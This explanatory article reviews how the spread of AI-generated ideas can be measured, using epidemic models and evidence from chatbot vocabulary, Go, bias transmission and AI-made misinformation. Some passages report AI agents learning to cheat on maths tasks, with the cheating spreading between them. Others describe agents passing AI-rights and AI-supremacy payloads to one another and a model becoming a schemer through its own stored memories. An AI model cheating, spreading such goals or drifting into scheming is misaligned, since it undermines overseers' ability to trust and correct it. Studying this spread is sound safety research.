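# Measuring how readily AI-generated ideas spread as a safety property

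## What it means for an idea to spread, and how spread is measured

Developers usually test AI models such as chatbots for safety by giving them questions or tasks and judging whether the answers are dangerous, false or abusive. These tests don't cover what happens to the answers afterwards, though they often spread. People repeat what a chatbot told them. Other AI systems read its text and act on it, and some of that text ends up in saved files or in the training data for later models. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should also test how readily people and machines copy what a model produces.

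Spreadability means how readily people or AI agents adopt an idea and pass it on, given a stated population and means of contact. (An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act with some independence, such as by running code or sending messages.) *frontier labs need an antimemetics division*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a direct test. Testers would set up groups of agents doing realistic work, such as running businesses or reviewing research, have one agent introduce a phrase or a political position, and track where it spreads. If falsehoods or antisocial ideas spread, the post counts that as a sign that the model is not safe to deploy.

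*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that an AI can start out with largely benign motivations and still develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment, after testing has ended. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, described a similar spread of behaviour in a Google DeepMind experiment where 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread through the group, and other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. A tester who read one agent's answer might well catch the cheating, but could not tell from it that other agents were about to cheat too.

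### What spreads, and by which routes

An idea here can be a phrase, a factual claim, a persona (a named character with its own manner that a chatbot plays), a goal or an instruction. What counts as adoption depends on the kind of idea. People adopt a phrase when they start using it and a claim when they believe it, while an agent adopts a goal when its later actions serve that goal. A host is a person or agent that has adopted an idea and can pass it on.

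In the simplest case, a model passes an idea to a person, who may pass it on to other people without further help from the AI. Agents can also pass ideas to each other in messages. Ideas spread more slowly through stored text, as when an agent writes something to a file that it or another agent reads later, or when a developer trains a new model on text that contains the idea.

Files matter to the spread of ideas because a language model works from its context, the text in front of it at the moment, and an idea that exists only there is lost when the context is cleared. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to transmit them to others. The text that carries an idea from one agent to the next is its payload. In one set-up, the agents lost their context after every session, so an idea could last only if the agent holding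 it had written it down. Long-term memory also creates a risk even with only one agent. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how an AI that behaves well at the start of a deployment could become a consistent schemer through updates to its own stored memories.

### Four steps

Spread can be split into four parts: a person meets the idea (exposure), takes it up (adoption), passes it on (retransmission), and keeps it long enough to pass it on again (retention). The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposed much the same division in the 1990s in *What makes a meme successful?*, where he multiplied four quantities: the share of encounters in which a person accepts the idea, the share of those people who remember it, the number of times each of them expresses it, and the number of people each expression reaches. If the product is above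 1, the idea spreads.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who hear a claim accept it, a tenth of those remember it, and each person who remembers it mentions it twice, to five people each time. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 0.5, which is below 1, so the claim dies out. The first two values are shares and cannot exceed 1, so growth has to come from repetition or audience size. If any of the four values is zero, the claim doesn't spread. Heylighen admitted that the theory gave no way to derive these values from the features of an idea, so the formula is more of a checklist than a forecasting tool.

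Still, the checklist is useful because an idea that succeeds at one step may not succeed at the next. *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (2015) tested urban legends. People recalled legends with social content more accurately than legends about threats to survival. But when 30 participants chose which legends to receive or pass on, the experiment found no significant difference between the types. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a modest difference, but a memory test alone would have shown only the advantage for social legends. Stubbersfield (2022) traces the idea of testing the steps separately to Allport and Postman's 1947 work on rumour, which separated perceiving a rumour, remembering it and reporting it.

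Persistence measures the duration of retention, or how long an idea stays in use after the exposure that introduced it has ended. On a given day, a catchphrase that people repeat for a week could have as many hosts as a belief that people hold for decades.

### Counting new hosts

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with two numbers, and researchers have borrowed both for ideas. The transmission probability, *p*, is the chance that one contact between a host and a newcomer produces a new host. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new hosts that each host produces. In the simplest case,

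$$R = \text{contacts per host} \times p.$$

If each host meets four newcomers and *p* is 0.2, then *R* = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and each generation of hosts is on average smaller than the one before: 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. That series adds up to 1/(1 − *R*), so the expected outbreak is 5 hosts, counting the first. If *p* is 0.3 instead, *R* is 1.2 and the generations grow on average. The twentieth generation after the first host has 1.2²⁰, or about 38, new hosts, which brings the total to about 225. An increase of only 0.1 in *p* makes this difference because it raises *R* above 1, which happens at *p* = 0.25 when each host has four contacts. In general, growth needs more than 1/*p* contacts per host, a rule of thumb that Papadopoulos and colleagues apply to the networks of AI agents for which they estimate *p*.

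These are averages, and single outbreaks vary a lot. If every host makes exactly four independent contacts at *p* = 0.3, about 60% of outbreaks still die out by chance, most of them early. A tester who released one such idea into one group of agents and saw it vanish would learn very little. The arithmetic also requires an unlimited supply of newcomers, but in a real population *R* falls as they run out.

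Even so, the branching model can fit real data closely. *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011) measured forwarding campaigns in which about 8.3% of recipients became spreaders, and each spreader sent the message to 2.96 others on average. Multiplying the two gives an *R* of 0.246, far below the threshold. The people who started the campaigns sent the message to 2.51 others on average, so the model predicts that a cascade (the tree of reposts or retellings that descends from one original) will average 1 + 2.51/(1 − 0.246), or 4.33 people. The measured average was within about 0.01 of this.

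The simple product breaks down when some people have far more contacts than others. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, give the correction for random networks. If *k* is the average number of contacts and *σ* the standard deviation, then *k* × *p* no longer has to exceed 1 but only

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/k)^2}.$$

With four contacts on average and a standard deviation of four, the threshold for the product falls to 0.5, so the idea with *p* = 0.2, which died out above, could now grow. An idea that spreads through contacts tends to reach people who have many of them, so its actual hosts produce more new hosts than an average member of the population would. *R* counted over those hosts is above 1, even though the naive product is 0.8. On a social network where a few accounts have tens of millions of followers, the threshold for the product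 drops towards zero.

### Broadcast or person to person

An idea can reach a million people because each of them heard it from a friend, or because they all watched the same broadcast. The total is the same in both cases, and the growth curve often is too. Goel and colleagues found that, in their sample of Twitter cascades, the one with the least person-to-person spread had almost the same curve of adoptions over time as the one with the most. Distinguishing the two kinds of spread requires reconstructing who got the idea from whom.

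Their measure for this is structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of nodes in a cascade. For a cascade *T* with *n* nodes,

$$\nu(T) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij},$$

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps on the shortest path between nodes *i* and *j*. Five nodes make ten pairs. In a star, where one person posts something and four others repost it directly, four of the pairs are one step apart and six are two steps apart, so the average is 16/10 = 1.6. In a chain, where each person passes the post to the next, the distances add up to 20 and the average is 2.0.

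That gap widens quickly with size. A star of any size stays below 2, while a chain of 100 nodes scores about 34. Tree depth is a simpler measure, but a single long branch can make a huge broadcast count as deep. Structural virality has flaws too (for example, two large broadcasts joined by a long path score high), but it is still used. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) calculated it for repost cascades at 15-minute intervals.

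Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion cascades of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter from 2011 and 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 nodes, or three reposts for every ten original posts. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 nodes. Even among images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions scored higher, between 7 and 8, perhaps because fewer large accounts broadcast them. So most of what people call "going viral" on Twitter was closer to broadcasting in those years.

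A chatbot is a kind of broadcaster. If a model gives the same odd phrase to ten million users and none of them repeats it, the phrase has ten million recipients and an *R* of zero among people.

### When one source is not enough

So far each contact has had the same chance of success, whoever it came from. Sociologists call this a simple contagion. For example, a person who hears a football score from one friend can pass it on without hearing it from a second. Repetition can still help, because each exposure is another chance. After *E* exposures the probability of adoption is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴱ, so four exposures at *p* = 0.2 give 59%, even if all four come from the same friend.

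Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, defined a complex contagion, such as joining a strike, as one that requires contact with two or more separate sources. Repeated exposure to the same source is not enough. They suggested that several sources may be needed because a costly action may be worthwhile only if others join in, a strange story is more credible when different people tell it, a new fashion looks less deviant once friends wear it, and excitement builds in a crowd. Sources are harder to count when the claims come from AI. Someone who gets the same claim from three assistants that run on one underlying model has had three exposures, but it is not obvious whether that person has had three sources or one.

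The distinction between simple and complex contagions affects which networks help an idea spread. Centola and Macy argued that long ties between distant groups, which carry news and diseases quickly, can hinder complex contagions because a person at the far end of a long tie hears from only one adopter. For a while the usual conclusion was that such ideas spread best in clustered networks, where people's friends are also friends with each other. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, found that this holds less often than people thought. In their model, each exposure has some probability of leading a person to adopt, and that probability rises once the person has met enough different adopters. Clustering supplies the extra adopters, but it also wastes contacts on people who have already adopted. Even under the most favourable conditions,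 clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations of the two probabilities. Clustering helped mainly when exposure to a single adopter almost never led to adoption and exposure to several almost always did.

### How ideas change as they spread

An epidemic model treats the thing that spreads as fixed, but ideas usually change as they spread. Cultural evolution, a field that goes back to work by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in the 1970s, studies these changes. It treats culture as an evolutionary process in which people produce variants of a story or a technique, others learn them, and some variants are learned more often than others. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) review the field's experiments in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*.

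Some of the selection depends on content. People retell negative information more than positive, social information more than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype more than details that do not. Language models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same stories. Other biases concern whom people copy, such as the majority or someone with prestige. Much of the evidence comes from transmission chains, experiments in which each participant learns from the previous one and teaches the next, as in the game of telephone. In one such experiment, participants resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous person's version as closely as they could. Errors of about 3%, too small to see, accumulated along each chain, so the sizes in different chains diverged.

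Richard Dawkins proposed the best-known version of the evolutionary view in 1976, when he coined the word "meme", chosen to sound like "gene", for a unit of culture that people copy. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, Blackmore summarises the argument that memes must be replicators, just as genes are, because people copy them from one another, the copies vary, and people choose which to copy.

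The anthropologist Dan Sperber has long objected to treating the spread of ideas as copying. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue that people partly reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. A student taking lecture notes writes a word correctly even if the lecturer misspelled it, because she already knows the spelling. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to infer its meaning, which she can't observe. If people reconstruct an idea in similar ways, different starting versions will move towards the same form, which Sperber and his colleagues call an attractor. Researchers also look for attractors in experiments where language models retell each other's stories. Reconstruction changes ideas in a preferred direction, unlike the handaxe errors, which had none. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians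 what’s the fuss about?*, describe the dispute as being about how much transmission preserves ideas and how much it transforms them. The answer probably differs between kinds of idea. Software agents can also copy a file letter for letter, which people rarely do.

The objection means that measuring spread requires both *R* and fidelity, which is how much of an idea's content survives each retelling. In some chains of agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues saw the rate of infection hold steady while the original ideology faded. One payload began as a call for AI rights, but after several hops the agents were only inviting each other to join a "chain of minds". Whether such an idea "spread" depends on how much change the tester allows before calling it a different idea.

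### Persuasiveness, reach and harm

Developers and researchers already measure several things that sound like spreadability, but a high score on one of them can coincide with a low score on spread.

Persuasiveness is how strongly a message changes the mind of whoever receives it. A message can convince every reader and still not spread if none of them repeats it. Papadopoulos and colleagues built one network in which the first infected agent could talk to only one other agent, which could talk to the rest. Payloads that had done well when the first agent could reach everybody tended to fail at the second hop in this network. They worked on the agent that heard from the first one, but that agent was poor at passing them on.

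Reach is the number of people who see something. The popular images and videos on Twitter had enormous reach. Their low structural virality shows that most of it came from a few big accounts rather than long chains of sharing.

Harm is the property easiest to confuse with spread, because the word "virus" suggests that whatever spreads is bad. In the mind virus experiments, harmful payloads generally spread less well than benign ones. A fondness for whales passed easily between agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that tends to resist overtly harmful payloads. Harm can also occur without spread, as is familiar from ordinary safety testing. A chatbot's instructions for making a poison could kill someone even if the only person who read them never shared them.

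### The idea, its hosts and their network

The same idea can have a different *p* with different hosts, so catchiness is not a property of the idea alone. Heylighen gives the example of an election result in Swaziland, which most people forget within a week unless they live there. Among AI agents, a payload about AI supremacy took hold in groups running on Gemini 3 Flash but not in groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the kind of task and the connections between agents were the same.

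The network can change how far an idea spreads even when the idea and the hosts stay the same. Wan and colleagues kept the number of people and the number of neighbours fixed and changed only who knew whom. For some behaviours, this determined whether adoption spread widely or stalled. In the worked example above, an idea with *p* = 0.2 and an average of four contacts died out when everyone had four contacts, but could grow when a few people had many more.

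A statement such as "this model's ideas have an *R* of 1.2" is incomplete without a description of who the hosts are, how they meet and how often. A developer can choose all of these when testing a model before release, but has much less control over them once the model is in use.

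## Words, Go moves and solutions that people copied from machines

Some of the best evidence that people copy machines comes from a handful of words, the board game Go and a few puzzles that psychologists designed. Researchers in cultural evolution use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines help to produce or pass on. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued in 2023 that machines are changing variation, transmission and selection, the three processes of cultural evolution. AI systems invent game strategies, chatbots pass ideas on to people, and recommender systems affect what people learn from each other. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which human preferences also shape language models, which then talk to people on a large scale.

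### Chatbot words in scientific papers

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within about two years hundreds of words had become much more common in scientific papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured the change by adapting a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then estimated how common each word would have been in 2024 without chatbots by extending its trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line.

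"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as this trend predicted. For common words, the difference is more informative than the ratio. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above the prediction. Altogether, 454 words were in clear excess in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, when the pandemic was bringing many new terms into journals. Nearly all the pandemic words were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", but new research topics can't explain the 2024 words, which were nearly all matters of style.

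If 5.2% of abstracts contain an unexpected "potential", then at least about 5.2% went through a chatbot. By combining many words, Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum to 13.5% for 2024. The true figure had to be higher, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without using any of the listed words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, worked out a correction. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a word, *p*ₕ the share that would contain it without chatbots, *p*ₘ the share among papers that a chatbot helped to write, and *β* the fraction of papers with such help. Then

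$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_h + \beta\,p_m.$$

Nobody knows *p*ₘ, but it can't exceed 1, and so

$$\beta \ge \frac{q - p_h}{1 - p_h}.$$

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", where the old trend predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word shows that at least 25% of abstracts were chatbot-edited. The bound is tighter for a set of words large enough that almost every chatbot-edited paper contains at least one. Using such sets on full papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of chatbot help by the end of 2025.

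That is an enormous reach, but it says little about what people adopted. A scientist who pastes a draft into a chatbot and publishes the result may never use the word "delve" herself. Word counts can't separate this from a scientist who has picked up the word and now types it unaided, as both papers acknowledge. Both teams think that borrowing is much the smaller effect. The geography fits their view: in 2025 the estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest, which is what one would expect if many authors use chatbots to fix their English. (Native speakers may also be better at deleting the odd words afterwards.)

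Some of the words have lasted better than others. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives yearly figures for abstracts in journals published by MDPI. "Crucial" went from 3.3% of abstracts in 2021 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025. "Enhance" rose from 3.1% to 8.9% and then to 11.6% over the same years. Authors may have learned to avoid some of the words, or newer models may use them less, but the counts alone don't show which.

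### The same words in speech

Speech is better evidence than writing, because people can't paste a chatbot's text into an unscripted conversation. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found early signs of chatbots' influence in about 1,000 machine-learning conference presentations. Words such as "significant" became more frequent in both the talks and the abstracts. But speakers often prepare conference talks in writing, possibly with a chatbot.

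Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore turned to podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns, then removed those that sounded scripted, using a classifier they had trained on human ratings of features such as hesitations, filler words and self-corrections. The classifier was right about 90% of the time. In the latest version of the study, 824,634 episodes remained, or 737,083 hours of talk.

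The researchers also needed to know how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They used the synthetic-control method, which builds a stand-in for the word from other words, called donors. To choose the donors, they had GPT models edit human texts and picked words that the models neither favoured nor avoided. They then found the weighted average of the donors' frequencies that best followed the monthly frequency of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The same average after the release gives the expected frequency. Close synonyms such as "explore" make bad donors because ChatGPT could have changed their use too.

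In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its stand-in 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, and there was none in sports podcasts. The increase was largest in fields where people were probably reading the most chatbot prose.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science podcasts and 35% in the general sample. By then the press and social media were mocking the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had stopped favouring it. The change in the models could explain a return to the expected level, but a drop well below it suggests that people had started to avoid the word. The newer models also remove "delve" from texts they edit, which may have contributed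 to the drop.

Other words lasted. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more frequent in science podcasts, 13 of them clearly so, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more frequent. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all too early for ChatGPT to have had an effect, the favoured words showed no such acceleration. "Underscore" became clearly less common in the podcasts, while the share of MDPI abstracts containing it rose from 0.1% to 2.5%. Podcast speakers and MDPI authors are different populations, but it looks as though chatbots were putting the word into papers without people adopting it themselves.

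The podcast study does fairly well at distinguishing changes in how people speak from people reading AI text aloud, but its classifier makes mistakes, and a host in a lively conversation can still read out a question that a chatbot wrote. The study gives much weaker evidence of where speakers picked up a word. A guest who says "meticulous" could have got it from ChatGPT, from a paper that ChatGPT edited or from another podcaster. Only a word picked up from another podcaster would count towards a reproduction number among people.

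In an experiment, 496 participants each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of their descriptions and the alternative in 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without a chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Adoption was therefore high and mostly unconscious, but the experiment tested persistence only over minutes and did not test whether participants passed the words on to other people.

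### Go after AlphaGo

Go players had much better reasons to copy a machine. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that looked strange to experts. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the most famous of them, Move 37. Players gained access to programs of similar strength over the next year or so.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored every move with KataGo, another superhuman program. The Decision Quality Index of a move is

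$$100\% - (\text{win rate after KataGo's choice} - \text{win rate after the player's move}).$$

If the move chosen by KataGo, a Go program, would give a player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49%, the move's quality index is 97%, which is 100% minus the three-point difference. The average index changed little for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016.

The researchers also measured originality. Nearly every game eventually reaches a move that makes its sequence of play different from every earlier game on record. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 25 scores 35. Novelty jumped after 2016, even though it should fall as the record grows and games take longer to differ from earlier ones.

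The new moves were also better than new moves used to be. Before the programs arrived, a new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals could have achieved all this by memorising the programs' openings. The improvement remained after they dropped the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when 99% of games no longer match any earlier game in the record and a player has no memorised answer, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. The jump in novelty hardly changed when they inserted 600,000 machine moves into the record just before the programs appeared,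 so that a memorised machine move would no longer count as new.

The players therefore seem to have adopted something more general than a list of moves, perhaps a better sense of which positions are good. Fidelity is hard to judge here because the exact moves changed but the useful part survived. The case also fits Sperber's view that learners reconstruct ideas instead of copying them.

The evidence is weaker on what caused the improvement and whether it would last. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so the causal argument relies on timing, although an improvement after 66 flat years is hard to attribute to much else. Players could consult the programs every day from 2017 onwards, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would survive without them. The game records also don't show how many players learned from a program and how many from a colleague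 who had used one.

### Machine solutions in human chains

Researchers can answer that last question with transmission chains, because they decide who sees the machine. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) put an algorithm into chains of eight players and found that its influence soon disappeared.

The players had to find a route of eight moves through a small network in which each move won or lost points. People tend to reject routes that start with a big loss, even if large gains follow. The researchers gave their algorithm the opposite tendency but tuned it to score about as well as a person. Each of 800 puzzles had two chains, one with eight people and one in which the algorithm played second. Every player watched the previous player's solution and then had 15 seconds to enter their own, without knowing whether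 a machine had been involved.

In puzzles where fear of losses was a handicap, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than otherwise expected. The next person's gain was about 13 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and later players gained nothing. Players copied high-scoring solutions more, but at equal scores they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human. Nobody had told them which solutions came from a machine, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference. They also copied less from human solutions with big losses. The chains drifted back to an attractor, the kind of route people find natural.

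A later experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), had a different outcome. The researchers recruited 1,155 people for a similar puzzle with much larger rewards for accepting short-term losses. A player who never accepted a loss could earn at most 2,000 points in ten moves. A player who took three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the better strategy by practising on 1,000 networks.

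Only one of the 600 participants in the human-only populations found the strategy, and it spread from there to four others. In every population with machines, people in the next generation picked it up, and in 9 out of 15 it was still in use in the last generation, four generations after the machines had gone. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation could describe the strategy in writing, and they used it on networks they had never seen, so they had learned a principle.

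The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | 2022 chains | 2025 populations |
|---|---|---|
| Whom players learned from | The one previous player | Their choice of five players, with scores shown |
| The machine's advantage | About human level, with a different bias | Far above nearly all humans |
| Practice | Watch once, then solve the same puzzle | Watch, repeat and solve, on four puzzles |
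| Routes to the next generation | One | Up to eight |
| Result | Gain lost after one or two people | Strategy kept to the end in 9 of 15 populations |

Letting people choose their teacher probably mattered a lot. About 87% of participants picked the highest scorer on their list, and in the first generation of learners 90% picked a machine. By the last generation, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine. Having several learners also helps, because one good student is enough to preserve the strategy, whereas a chain breaks as soon as one person fails to learn it. But the researchers changed all these features at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

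Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people. It must be hard for people to find on their own, they must be able to learn it, and its advantage must be easy to see. In their simulations, a strategy that was hard to learn failed to spread, and so did a better strategy when learners couldn't tell who was doing well. The range of difficulty that meets the first two conditions may be narrow, since people in pilot tests found the simpler strategies without help but couldn't learn the ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves.

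None of the three conditions requires the discovery to be good for anyone. Participants chose their teachers by score, so a strategy that scored well but caused harm the score didn't measure would have had the same advantage.

### People who learned a machine's mistakes

People can learn errors from machines in much the same way. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first asked 50 people to judge whether sets of 12 faces, each shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Because the answers were noisy, the network could improve its predictions by relying on the small bias in them.

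New participants then judged hundreds of sets, seeing the network's answer after each of their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they had learned the bias and weren't just deferring to the machine. People who saw other people's answers didn't learn such a bias, partly because those answers were less biased.

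The source's label also affected the results. When the researchers told participants that the network was another person, the final figure was only 55%. People picked up a bias from human answers presented as an AI's, but not from the same kind of answers labelled as human. A test of how readily people adopt a model's output could therefore give different results depending on whether they know it comes from an AI.

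In another task from the same study, people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. An algorithm that always overestimated made their estimates drift upwards, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to where people started, the two effects were equally large, so the algorithm's influence depended little on whether it was right. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, which suggests that they would have trouble filtering out the bad influence themselves.

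Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns didn't shift in this way. The researchers leave open how long any of these biases last.

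Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop receiving its advice. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on all ten samples of one particular mixture. In the first experiment, people with this advice misjudged 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. In a second experiment, participants then classified 25 more samples without help, and those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors, even though the rule was simple and the right answer was visible in the picture.

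This is persistence in the strict sense, but only within a single session. There is also some evidence from real clinics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. In new experiments, Vicente and Matute tried to prevent such learning. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

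## AI-made misinformation on social media

Social media platforms count how often people share a post, information that word counts and Go records lack. Researchers have used these counts mostly to study false posts, and they began doing so years before chatbots and image generators became popular.

### False news before generative AI

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, compared about 126,000 cascades of news stories on Twitter (now X) from 2006 to 2017. They looked for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, traced each reply back to the original tweet and collected that tweet's retweets. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

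People who spread false news had fewer followers than those who spread true news, so large accounts don't explain the difference in spread. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verification, the researchers found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. False stories also differed more from what people had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories about equally.

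Fact-checkers don't choose stories at random, and their attention might help a story spread. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. False stories spread further in that sample too.

False cascades were also deeper, broader and higher in structural virality, but Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that size explained almost all of this apparent difference in how false news spread. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape nearly vanished. Ugander told Stanford Engineering that a story that reaches many people has to spread broadly, deeply or both. Videos, images, news and petitions kept their distinct shapes at equal sizes, which showed that the method could detect real differences.

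Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in infectiousness, with false news having a higher transmission probability, *p*. A modest difference in *p* can have a large effect on the size of a cascade. Suppose each person who shares a true story produces 0.5 new sharers on average (*R* = 0.5). The branching model then gives an average cascade of 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 people. If people are 70% more likely to share a false story, its *R* is 0.85 and its average cascade is 6.7 people. Because the mechanisms are similar, restraining large accounts or flagging long chains of sharing would slow true news along with false, as Ugander pointed out to Stanford News (2021).

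There is less evidence on persistence. According to *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, cascades of false rumours on Twitter lasted 150 hours on average, compared with 72 hours for true ones, but larger cascades may take longer to finish. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, followed 123 stories over longer periods and counted how often each one returned, defined as a new peak in daily tweets at least a week from any other peak and at least a tenth as high as the story's highest day. Ambiguity, meaning a verdict such as "half true", predicted returns better than falsehood did. Even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation between stories, so it is a poor basis for forecasting which ones will last.

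### AI-made posts on X

None of this research separates AI-made falsehoods from other falsehoods. To do that, researchers have used Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system. Contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if people with differing views rate it helpful.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had at least one such note. They used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to classify whether the text of each note indicated that the post contained AI-generated content. By this test, 6,024 posts (7.33%) did, and about 87% of those carried an image or a video. To check the labels, three trained people picked the post in each of 100 pairs that seemed more likely to be AI-generated.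 Their choices matched Gemma's labels 92% of the time on average.

Gemma then rated the posts themselves. It gave the lowest believability rating to 77% of AI-made posts and 62% of the others, and the lowest harm rating to 38% of AI-made posts and 28% of the others. AI-made posts were about twice as likely to be entertainment and a third as likely to be about health. The researchers had told Gemma that fact-checkers considered every post misleading, which may have lowered its believability ratings. Human coders agreed with those ratings 83% of the time, the lowest agreement for any label.

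The AI-made posts came from accounts with 596,000 followers on average, compared with 882,000 for the other posts. The accounts were also younger, at 6.9 years compared with 8.3. ("Smaller" is relative here, and a few enormous accounts pull both averages up.)

Drolsbach and colleagues tested whether AI-made posts spread more with a regression of the form

$$\log \mathbb{E}[Y] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{AI} + \text{controls},$$

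where *Y* is a post's number of reposts, likes or views, and AI is 1 for an AI-made post and 0 for any other. The controls were the post's sentiment, believability, harmfulness, topic and type of media, the month, and the account's followers, followed accounts, age and verification. The ratio of expected counts for otherwise similar posts is then $e^{\beta_1}$. For reposts *β*₁ was 0.148, which gives a ratio of about 1.16.

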